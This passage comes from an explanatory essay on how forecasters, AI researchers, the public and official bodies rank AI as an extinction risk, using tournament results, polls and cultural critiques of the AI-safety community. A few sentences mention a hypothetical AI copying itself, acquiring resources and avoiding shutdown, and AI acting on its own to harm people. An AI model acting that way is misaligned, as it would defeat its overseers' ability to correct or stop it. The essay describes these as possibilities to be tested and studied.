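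Participants then searched for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change somebody's mind. They and the organisers wrote about 250 and made forecasts on the best ones. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar testing group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

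This seems disappointing, but probability theory limits how much anyone can expect to learn. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *C* a positive answer to the crux. A consistent forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by their chances:

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* | not *C*)

A sceptic who starts at 0.1 per cent therefore can't expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1 per cent. A one-in-five chance would by itself add at least 0.2 per cent to the average of the sceptic's possible later estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly good crux. A worried participant at 25 per cent might see a 20 per cent chance of news that would lower the estimate to 6.2 per cent, and otherwise move up to 29.7. A sceptic at 1 per cent might see a 20 per cent chance of news that would raise the estimate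 to 3.37 per cent, and otherwise drop to 0.41. Even if each received the news most favourable to the other side, the worried participant's estimate would still be nearly twice the sceptic's.

The two camps also differed on what evidence would change their views. The concerned participants would respond mainly to progress in alignment research, and the sceptics to new lethal technologies or a demonstration of an AI system seeking power. The economic effects of AI over the next few years would change few minds.

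The two camps' longer-term forecasts were closer. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned camp put it at 40. "Very bad" covered human extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery, whether caused by misaligned AI or deliberate misuse. But the camps still differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned camp's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

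Much of the apparent dispute about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about when it would become dangerous. The sceptics had not dismissed the danger. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and several found their own estimates uncomfortably high.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that different starting assumptions lay behind the disagreement about timing. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a lifetime improbable even before considering the details of AI. The concerned camp started from the large mammals that disappeared when humans arrived on most continents, and asked why humanity should fare better against something cleverer. They were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps. Neither starting assumption follows from knowing how neural networks work, so this is better evidence that the disagreement comes from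 worldview than from technical knowledge.

There was also some evidence that each camp deferred to its own peers. One of the most informative cruxes for each camp was whether those peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly sensible, since a trusted colleague who changes their mind has probably learned something, but they accept that social pressure could produce the same answers.

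### Who was right about the next three years

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by the middle of 2025. This slightly weakens the superforecasters' claim to attention, which rests on their accuracy over short periods.

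Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters predicted that an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts predicted 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary summary, says superforecasters gave the AI progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while domain experts gave it 24.6 per cent.

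The group that was more worried about AI was also less wrong about how quickly it would improve. This doesn't show that the group was right about the danger too. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

The check is limited because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so simple rules such as extending the existing trend did very well. Anyone who habitually predicts that nothing dramatic will happen would also have scored well, and would continue to do so until a catastrophe occurred. The questions also covered much more than AI, so the lack of a correlation across all of them doesn't rule out one among forecasts of AI progress alone.

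Even a perfect record of predicting AI progress would not settle the disagreement about AI risk. Both camps in the adversarial collaboration expected very powerful AI this century but drew opposite conclusions about the danger. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the month of the Olympiad result and still believe that companies will keep very powerful AI under control.

One reader of the tournament announcement noticed that Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, and the forecasting site Metaculus had done outstandingly well in Scott Alexander's annual contest, and that both were more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters belong to overlapping social circles. FRI had used a different measure and found the opposite pattern, with the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts giving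 lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source.

### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a continuing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts the same questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

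In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. On this question they expected slightly faster progress, if anything. The panel's experts are not the same people as in 2022, and the definition is demanding because the system must outdo the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that superforecasters worry less about AI because they expect slower progress. Both groups' forecasts may be too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* suggests, based on recent benchmark results, that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

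After publishing *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of an early result, because readers noticed that the question had asked panellists to predict each other's answers. Forecasting that 20 per cent of experts will choose a scenario is different from forecasting a 20 per cent chance that it happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later wave of the panel, addresses danger more directly. It asked for the chance of a disaster that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, first from any source and then directly from AI. The two answers give AI's share of the total risk. A share above half would make AI the greatest risk, but a lower share wouldn't settle its rank, because the panel wasn't asked to estimate pandemics and nuclear war separately on the same scale.

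Experts and superforecasters have agreed more readily about nearer and more concrete dangers. Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wrote in the discussion of *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* that the two groups tend to agree fairly closely on how AI affects the risk of biological and cyber attacks. In one such FRI study, the median expert in biology or biosecurity put the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities. The added risk comes from people using AI systems to do harm, which could happen even if the systems were perfectly obedient.

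## The general public and official risk lists

Most people in the communities described so far don't put AI first, and neither do most of the general public, but polls suggest that the share who do is smaller among the public. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the single most likely cause of human extinction and estimated that 4 per cent of adults would choose AI. On LessWrong in 2016, AI got about 17 per cent of the votes for the disaster most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity. The two polls offered different options, but the American one came after the release of ChatGPT, which should have narrowed the gap. The LessWrong user who said that the forum's share for AI was very high compared with most communities gave no figures but was probably right.

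In a 2023 YouGov poll, 17 per cent of Britons named AI as a cause of human extinction, the same share as among LessWrong users. The figures are not directly comparable, because YouGov let people choose up to three causes, whereas LessWrong users could choose only one.

### How the format changes the answer

| Format | Where and when | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause from a list | United States, April 2023 | 4% | 42% |
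| Up to three causes from a list | Britain, 2023 | 17% | 55% |
| Up to three causes from a list | United States, August 2025 | 16% | 55% |
| Up to three causes from a list | United States, September 2025 | 12% | 51% |
| Three causes in people's own words | United States | about 7% | – |
| Three causes in people's own words | Netherlands | about 11% | – |
| Three causes in people's own words | Britain, summer 2024 | 9% | 42% |

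When people could name only one threat, they chose nuclear war about ten times as often as AI. The ratio was little more than three to one when they could name three, because people could add AI as a second or third choice. If American opinion didn't change much between 2023 and 2025, about three quarters of the Americans who named AI in August 2025 thought something else was more likely.

Grouping the options can change which threat comes first. In 2022 YouGov gave British adults only two options, a technological cause, "like artificial intelligence or nuclear weaponry", and an environmental one, such as climate change or an asteroid. More chose the environmental cause, by 51 per cent to 27 (YouGov, 2022), although Britons put nuclear war above climate change when both were on a longer list. The environmental option combined two popular answers, while the technological one combined nuclear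 war, the most popular answer, with AI, which few people chose before 2023.

Other pollsters have asked about each threat separately. When YouGov did this in 2023, 17 per cent of Americans called AI a very likely cause of extinction and another 27 per cent called it somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities notes that AI still scored below nuclear weapons and asteroid impacts. The question also had no time limit, so people could have been thinking of the very distant future. Rethink Priorities added time limits in its own poll and estimated that 9 per cent of Americans thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty.

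Naming a cause of extinction may itself make people more worried. YouGov found that people were more likely to express concern about extinction when the question mentioned a possible cause, even though extinction from one cause can't be more probable than extinction from any cause. AI Impacts' surveys of researchers showed a similar pattern.

### What Britons named without a list

An open question avoids suggesting answers. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked one in the United States and the Netherlands. Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) repeated the question with a larger sample. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, 1,452 adults in Great Britain listed the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years.

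A language model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the answers into 20 categories and then checked its own sorting, and the researchers went through the results by hand. They weighted the sample to match the adult population by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote at the 2024 election. These were the results for the main threats:

| Cause named | Share of British adults |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
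| Nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| War, without mention of such weapons | about 33% |
| Asteroids, solar flares and other cosmic events | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |
| Pollution and other environmental damage | about 7% |

Each of the two approximate figures comes from subtracting one category from a combined total, since Rethink Priorities reports that such totals were close to the sum of their parts. One of these totals is the 75 per cent who named war or weapons of mass destruction. War as a whole was therefore the most common fear, and climate change leads the table only because the researchers split war into two categories.

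A smaller share of people named AI in the open survey than in YouGov's 2023 poll, where 17 per cent chose it from a list. Most other threats were named more often, with climate change rising from 38 to 58 per cent. Part of that rise is because nearly everyone in the open survey named three causes, while YouGov's respondents seem to have chosen about two on average. AI's fall is more striking given that people named more causes. Rethink Priorities tentatively suggests that people may not think of AI until they see it on a list, or may think of it but fear looking silly.

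Its American poll contains some evidence for the second explanation. Respondents guessed what percentage of other people thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. The mean guess was 18 per cent and the median 13, but only 9 per cent said they held this view themselves. People may find it easier to attribute an embarrassing belief to others than to admit it, but they may also be bad at guessing what others think.

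The first explanation has some support too. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* (2023) found that 18 per cent of Britons said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while half thought first of its effects on everyday life, such as jobs. So most people don't readily connect AI with extinction, whichever of the two they are asked about.

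Even the 9 per cent probably overstates the fear of misaligned AI, because the category included any mention of AI or robots. Someone who expected a dictator to use AI weapons would count. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own.

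### A 15 per cent risk near the bottom of the list

In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at around 15 per cent. That is higher than the median estimate of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 and about forty times the median estimate of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Yet almost no Americans chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

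A single-choice poll counts only the people who put AI above every other threat, so someone who gives AI 15 per cent and nuclear war 20 adds nothing to AI's total. Answers also varied widely around the median. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, so the many people who dismissed the danger must have been balanced by many who gave figures well above 15.

Reading the 15 per cent as a forecaster's probability would be a mistake. The American single-choice poll named five threats, and AI came last. Someone who agreed with that order and gave AI a 15 per cent chance of ending humanity would have to give each of the other four at least 15 per cent. If the threats were independent, the chance that at least one of them would end humanity would be at least 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56 per cent. Few people seem to think the risk is that high. In YouGov's 2022 poll, 47 per cent of Britons thought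 that humanity would last at least another thousand years or would never die out.

Many respondents probably use 15 per cent to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The experiment in which people gave far lower estimates when they answered in odds supports this. Choosing from a fixed list is easier, since people can think nuclear war is more dangerous than AI without having any idea how likely either is.

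Other answers suggest that many people have no settled view of advanced AI. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2023 that 67 per cent of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people. In an October 2025 YouGov poll reported by Android Central (2025), 61 per cent said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. It is more plausible that some people agree with whichever statement a pollster shows them than that opinion reversed in the two and a half years between the polls, since AI improved a great deal over that period.

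People who say they expect extinction don't always treat it as important. In the 2023 poll, 72 per cent of Americans worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. Those who did worry were more likely to expect AI to do general harm than to cause extinction, perhaps because losing a job is easier to picture.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a starker contrast from a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. Only about 2 per cent of voters did both, because 25 per cent expected extinction but didn't name AI. So about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction named AI, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. The published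 figures are rounded, so the true difference could be larger or even zero. Either way, thinking that AI would probably end humanity had surprisingly little effect on what people wanted politicians to deal with.

"Don't care" is a harsh description of these voters, because some may expect extinction in the distant future and others may think no government can prevent it.

### Has AI moved up since 2023?

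AI had risen in the British ranking of threats to human survival by 2023. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence as a top threat to human survival* (2023) reports that only 5 per cent of Britons chose it in 2016. By 2023, 17 per cent did, while the share choosing a meteor strike in YouGov's polling had fallen from 26 to 20 per cent. AI was joint fifth with the bees dying out, just behind a meteor strike but far behind nuclear war.

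In the United States, AI ranked fifth in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. Six weeks later it ranked seventh in YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), with 12 per cent, down from 16. A religious apocalypse was two points ahead of it. Chance could just about produce a drop of that size with samples like these. The second poll also asked about God and the end of the world predicted in the Book of Revelation, which may have made people think more about other threats. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book the same month as the second poll, and it evidently hadn't changed the public's ranking by then.

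These seem to be the latest published results for that question, so they can't show whether AI has risen in the ranking since the incidents and warnings of summer 2026. Surveys of stated concern are much more recent:

- In 2023, 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61 and 44 per cent.
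- In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in mid-September 2026, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The figures come from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).
- In the Quinnipiac poll, published on 30 September 2026, 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.
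- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

Only the YouGov figures are part of a series. Among all American adults, 46 per cent were concerned in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 43 per cent that November (YouGov, 2023). Quinnipiac's 73 per cent does not show that concern then rose sharply, because YouGov asked about the possibility that AI *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether it *could* threaten human survival, which is much easier to agree with. In a December 2025 poll, before the incidents, YouGov found that 75 per cent of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

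Concern has risen among American liberals, but the comparison with 2023 can't show how much of the rise came after the incidents. Quinnipiac found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since its March 2026 poll. But in an Opinium poll described in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four British adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings.

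AI has also climbed in Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears, which has little to do with extinction. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI entered the top ten in 2026 for the first time. Corrupt officials came first, as usual, followed by another world war and AI harming the political process. AI hurting the economy came seventh, and both AI fears ranked well above climate change. Chapman did the fieldwork in spring, so the summer's events can't explain the result. If fear of war has grown along with fear of AI, nuclear war may have kept its lead as the expected cause of extinction.

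### Politics and work

The rise in liberals' concern about AI suggests that ideology shapes such concern, because conservatives had access to much the same news and did not become more worried. President Trump's enthusiasm for AI and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence have made the subject more partisan, which may partly explain the change. The two sides were closer in the Politico poll, though. Among people who voted for the left in 2024, 72 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 61 per cent of those who voted for the right. In each group, 17 per cent thought that it almost certainly would.

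Rankings have tended to show the opposite political pattern. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 18 per cent of Republicans and 12 per cent of Democrats named AI. In the British open survey, supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to mention AI most. The researchers suspected that this was partly because respondents could name only three threats, which left more room for AI among those who don't believe in climate change.

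YouGov's figures suggest that a poll can make Republicans look more worried about AI when they are mainly less worried about climate change and pandemics. Among Democrats, 56 per cent chose climate change and 35 per cent a pandemic, compared with 12 and 19 per cent of Republicans. With those two threats left out, AI made up a similar share of each party's remaining choices, about 9 per cent for Democrats and 11 per cent for Republicans.

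Working with technology seems to matter even less. In another survey, YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 43 per cent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry. But the industry's workers were less likely to be undecided, and among people with an opinion they were slightly less concerned than the public, at about 46 per cent against 48. The question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, and the technology industry employs many people who don't program. Still, like Zhang and Dafoe's survey, this one gives no sign that professional bias makes technical workers more afraid.

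Age makes a bigger difference. In August 2025, 21 per cent of Americans under 30 named AI as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 11 per cent of those aged 65 or over. Younger people were also more likely to say they understood AI very well (34 per cent, compared with 5 per cent). Knowledge might explain their concern, but so might a general tendency to worry about the future, since they were also nearly twice as likely to name climate change. In the Chapman survey, heavy users of AI worried less about it, which is hard to reconcile with familiarity causing fear. In Britain, more educated people were no more likely than others to name AI.

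### Official and expert lists

Organisations that publish lists of threats usually measure something other than the chance of extinction. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared the charity's list of pressing problems with the public's ranking in 2023. The charity's top two problems, AI and catastrophic pandemics, were lower on the public's list. One reason it gave is that its list favours neglected problems, which doesn't imply a disagreement with the public about danger. The other is that it doesn't think climate change is very likely to cause human extinction.

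The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, surveyed more than 1,300 experts and leaders for the 2026 edition of its annual Global Risks Report. They rated the likely severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, over the next two years and over the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over two years and 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk between the two lists. Confrontation between states through tariffs, sanctions and similar measures ranked first over two years, and extreme weather ranked first over ten.

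The ranking doesn't measure the chance of extinction because respondents rate severity on a scale that stops at 7. An expert who expects AI to cause mass unemployment and one who expects it to kill everyone may both give it the top score. The AI category also combines accidents with deliberate misuse and includes harm to businesses, and the ranking covers only the next ten years. AI's jump between the two lists is therefore more informative than its place on either, since it shows that these experts expect the harm to grow. They answered in 2025, before the following summer's incidents.

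Governments compile risk registers to help emergency services and businesses prepare. The 2025 edition of Britain's National Risk Register scores the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5. It covers attacks that could happen within two years and accidents or natural events that could happen within five. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes the most extreme and improbable versions. Any disaster that kills more than 1,000 people gets the highest score for fatalities, so one that killed 2,000 would get the same fatality score as one that killed the whole population.

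That ranking doesn't include AI as such. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, one that develops gradually, and analyses such risks separately from sudden emergencies such as floods and pandemics. AI's absence doesn't mean that officials think it is harmless, or that they have judged it less likely than nuclear war to end humanity. A register helps a government decide how many hospital beds, generators and vaccines the country might need, so it isn't designed to compare risks of human extinction.

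## Accounts of the belief as culture, religion, ideology or business interest

Scholars and critics have tried to explain why some communities rank misaligned AI as the greatest risk when the public and official bodies don't. Some describe the belief as part of a close-knit research culture, and others as a secular religion, an ideology descended from eugenics, or a story that suits AI companies. Many of these writers also think the fear is mistaken, but explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that it is false.

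### When the origin of a belief matters

Judging a belief true or false by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is poor evidence, but later experiments confirmed that the molecule is a ring. Misaligned AI could likewise be dangerous even if everyone who fears it got the idea from a Harry Potter fan fiction.

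The origin of a belief matters when someone treats other people's opinions as evidence. Suppose Daniel gives a 10 per cent chance that AI is a serious danger, then learns that a friend in the field thinks it is. He estimates a 60 per cent chance that the friend would think so if the danger were real, and a 20 per cent chance if it weren't. The friend's opinion triples the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, and Daniel's estimate rises to 25 per cent. A second friend who reached the same opinion independently would raise it to 50 per cent, but one who had copied the first would leave it at 25.

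If Daniel then discovered that the first friend would have held this opinion whether or not the danger was real, he should go back to 10 per cent. He shouldn't go to zero, because the discovery isn't evidence against the danger.

Few people can check every step of the case for AI risk, which concerns machines that don't exist yet, so most rely partly on other people's judgement. It is reasonable for them to ask how those people reached that judgement, though someone who can check the argument for themselves needn't care who made it.

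### A research culture with its own forums and prizes

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They argue that it formed as overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism merged. They analyse four of its activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

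They begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows forum debates and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student gets a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading research the same community has posted online. At every stage, the student learns about AI from people who already worry about its risks. In this way, new members can produce research that attracts more members.

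Money helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to it through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues observe that the community is still thriving, so it can't have depended on this money alone.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats their work as an ethnography and draws on it to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture, in which people repeat one another's mistakes because they all learned to think the same way. The paper proposes a code of conduct that would require researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the field lost some of academia's strengths when it built its own intellectual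 world. *Epistemics part 1 introduction*, a critique of effective altruism, adds that many of the movement's canonical texts are by young authors who have no advanced degree in the subject and have produced little scholarly work.

If this account is right, insiders should hold beliefs that equally knowledgeable outsiders don't, and insiders who hold one of these beliefs should tend to hold the others. The LessWrong surveys show signs of the second pattern, since members who supported Yudkowsky's institute were also more likely to accept his views on quantum mechanics.

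Field's survey of AI experts fits the first prediction only in part. Safety researchers differed sharply from academics and industry engineers on whether people overstate catastrophic risks. But all three groups tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks, with mean scores out of 5 of 4.71 for safety researchers, 3.95 for academics and 3.71 for industry engineers. All three also tended to reject the idea that safety work wastes time, industry engineers most firmly. Because the sample included so few safety researchers, the survey at most suggests that the safety community differs from other experts in how worried it is but agrees with them that the problem deserves work.

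Open Philanthropy has also paid for criticism of its views, which a closed community would probably not do. In 2023 it ran a contest for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. According to Schukraft (2023), it received 135 entries and awarded prizes of $25,000 to $50,000. It gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the tournament in which superforecasters thought extinction by AI much less likely than the experts did. However, Open Philanthropy chose the questions, and people who thought they were the wrong ones had less to gain by entering.

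Having an epistemic culture doesn't discredit a field. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the concept by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists, and her work hasn't led people to doubt that protons exist. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately exclude other communities, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than the rest. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination, as separate research silos. If working in a silo made a belief untrustworthy, the beliefs of critics in AI ethics would be untrustworthy too.

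Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compare work on neglected tropical diseases, cultured meat and AI safety within effective altruism. They argue that claims to scientific and technical expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their giving. People who fear AI are therefore not the only ones who rank problems and claim authority over them.

The culture account is most useful for judging how much weight to give the community's agreement. If a thousand members learned the argument from the same few essays, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if each had reached it independently. The case of Daniel's second friend shows the same problem on a smaller scale.

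### Religion: documented parallels and loose ones

Critics have long compared the fear of AI to a religious faith. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, mentions a Washington Post article about students at elite universities. The article quotes people who think the claims about AI "sound closer to a religion than research". Cegłowski made much the same point with his example of robed strangers and their UFO.

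Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the comparison more carefully in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*. He analysed popular books by roboticists and futurists such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. In the books he found the main elements of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing: a feeling of being out of place in this world, the expectation of a new one, and the hope of living there in a purified body, which for Moravec meant copying the mind into a machine.

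The writers Geraci studied mostly looked forward to this future, so his account fits the optimistic singularitarians of the 1990s much better than it fits people who expect AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky began to fear AI only after giving up a similar optimism. Religious apocalypses include destruction as well as salvation, but they usually spare the faithful, whereas in Yudkowsky and Soares's book a misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, including its opponents.

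The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied an idea posted on LessWrong in 2010, when a member called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post, which made the idea famous as "Roko's basilisk". In a 2018 article, Singler compared it with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal. She discussed it as an example of implicit religion, meaning commitments that work like religious ones although the people who hold them don't call them religious. However, most of the members who discussed Roko's argument rejected it, so it is weak evidence of what the forum as a whole believed.

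Singler has also collected social media posts in which people say, often as a joke, that an algorithm has "blessed" them. People evidently use religious language about AI far outside the rationalist community, including about software that recommends videos.

| Parallel with religion | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Early members hoped to become immortal | Documented in members' own recollections |
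| Popular books on AI follow an apocalyptic plot | Documented by Geraci, mainly for optimists |
| Members discussed a punishing superintelligence | Documented, but most of them rejected the idea |
| Yudkowsky is a prophet and his essays are scripture | Analogy |
| Meetups are church services | Analogy |
| Work on AI risk is a form of Pascal's wager | Analogy, and a poor one unless the risk is tiny |

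In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make the argument in the last row. If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it outweighs every other problem, just as any chance of hell outweighs every earthly concern. They add that society spends little on deflecting asteroids because a large strike is so unlikely.

This objection is fair against anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by infinity. But most AI researchers who worry about extinction don't give tiny probabilities, and a 5 or 10 per cent chance of extinction is worth taking seriously without invoking infinities. Toby Ord thinks AI is 100,000 times as likely as an asteroid or comet to cause an existential catastrophe. He may be badly wrong, but the comparison with asteroids works only if AI is also very unlikely to cause extinction, which is the point in dispute.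 *Big bang, low bar* argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it.

If the belief worked like a religion, believers should keep it despite contrary evidence. In the 1950s the psychologist Leon Festinger and his colleagues followed a small group that expected a flood to destroy much of the world on a particular date. When no flood came, several members became more committed and began to seek publicity. LessWrong users and AI researchers brought their forecasts forward as AI improved. This counts slightly against the religious account, though an excited believer might bring the date forward too. A long period without progress would be a better test, because someone who follows the evidence should then push the date back and become less sure of it.

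### TESCREAL and the charge of eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer an ideological explanation. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means a modern movement whose followers hope humanity will merge with technology and spread through space. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies form a single bundle that drives the race to build AGI.

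They trace the bundle to eugenics. The first wave of eugenics tried to change populations over generations by controlling who had children, and the second hoped to alter individuals directly with genetic engineering and other technologies. The biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and an organised transhumanist movement appeared in the late 1980s. The Extropians belonged to it, and in 1991 one of them coined the word "Singularitarian". They then trace it through Yudkowsky and LessWrong to effective altruism, where longtermism developed.

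Much of this history is well documented. Gebru and Torres go further, arguing that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build AGI and that companies use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, according to Jaiswal (2025), they also doubt that anyone can make AGI safe, because its uses are undefined. They want researchers to build systems for specific tasks instead. Yudkowsky and Soares, though bitter opponents of Gebru and Torres, also want to stop the race to superintelligence.

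Gebru and Torres mainly explain why people *build* AGI. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, presents their paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in the field. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres extends the explanation to fear of AI, arguing that people who promote AI and people who expect it to end the world share origins in the bundle.

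That may be true, but a common origin can't explain why the two groups disagree, with some people trying to build AGI as fast as possible and others calling for an international ban. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. It does identify where the groups got some of their vocabulary and their expectation that AI will transform the world, but it doesn't reliably predict what any particular member thinks should happen next. Globaia, which has published a guide to the paper, cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views in the bundle.

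If ideology produces the fear, people who hold the ideology should be more worried, and people without it should rarely reach the same conclusion. The effective altruists' surveys support the first prediction, since members' beliefs about digital minds and the far future correlated with favouring AI as a cause. The second prediction fits the evidence less well. Hinton and Bengio came to fear AI after careers in neural network research. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, decades before the Extropians started their mailing list.

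The link to eugenics is the part of the thesis most open to the charge of genetic fallacy. Huxley's opinions about heredity have no bearing on whether a machine would resist being switched off. They would be relevant if people who fear AI had inherited attitudes from eugenics that make them discount the suffering of the poor or the disabled, since that would affect which dangers they put first. Showing this would take evidence of what those people think now, which the history of their ideas can't supply.

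In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman makes the stronger accusation that the movement is a "Trojan horse" its leaders use to make transhumanism respectable, partly by replacing their old enthusiasm for technology with a concern for safety. This doesn't fit well with Yudkowsky's own account, in which he changed his mind publicly and lost status for it. If the fear were a disguise, the leaders would probably also have hidden their transhumanism, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote about theirs openly.

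### Whether talk of extinction serves AI companies

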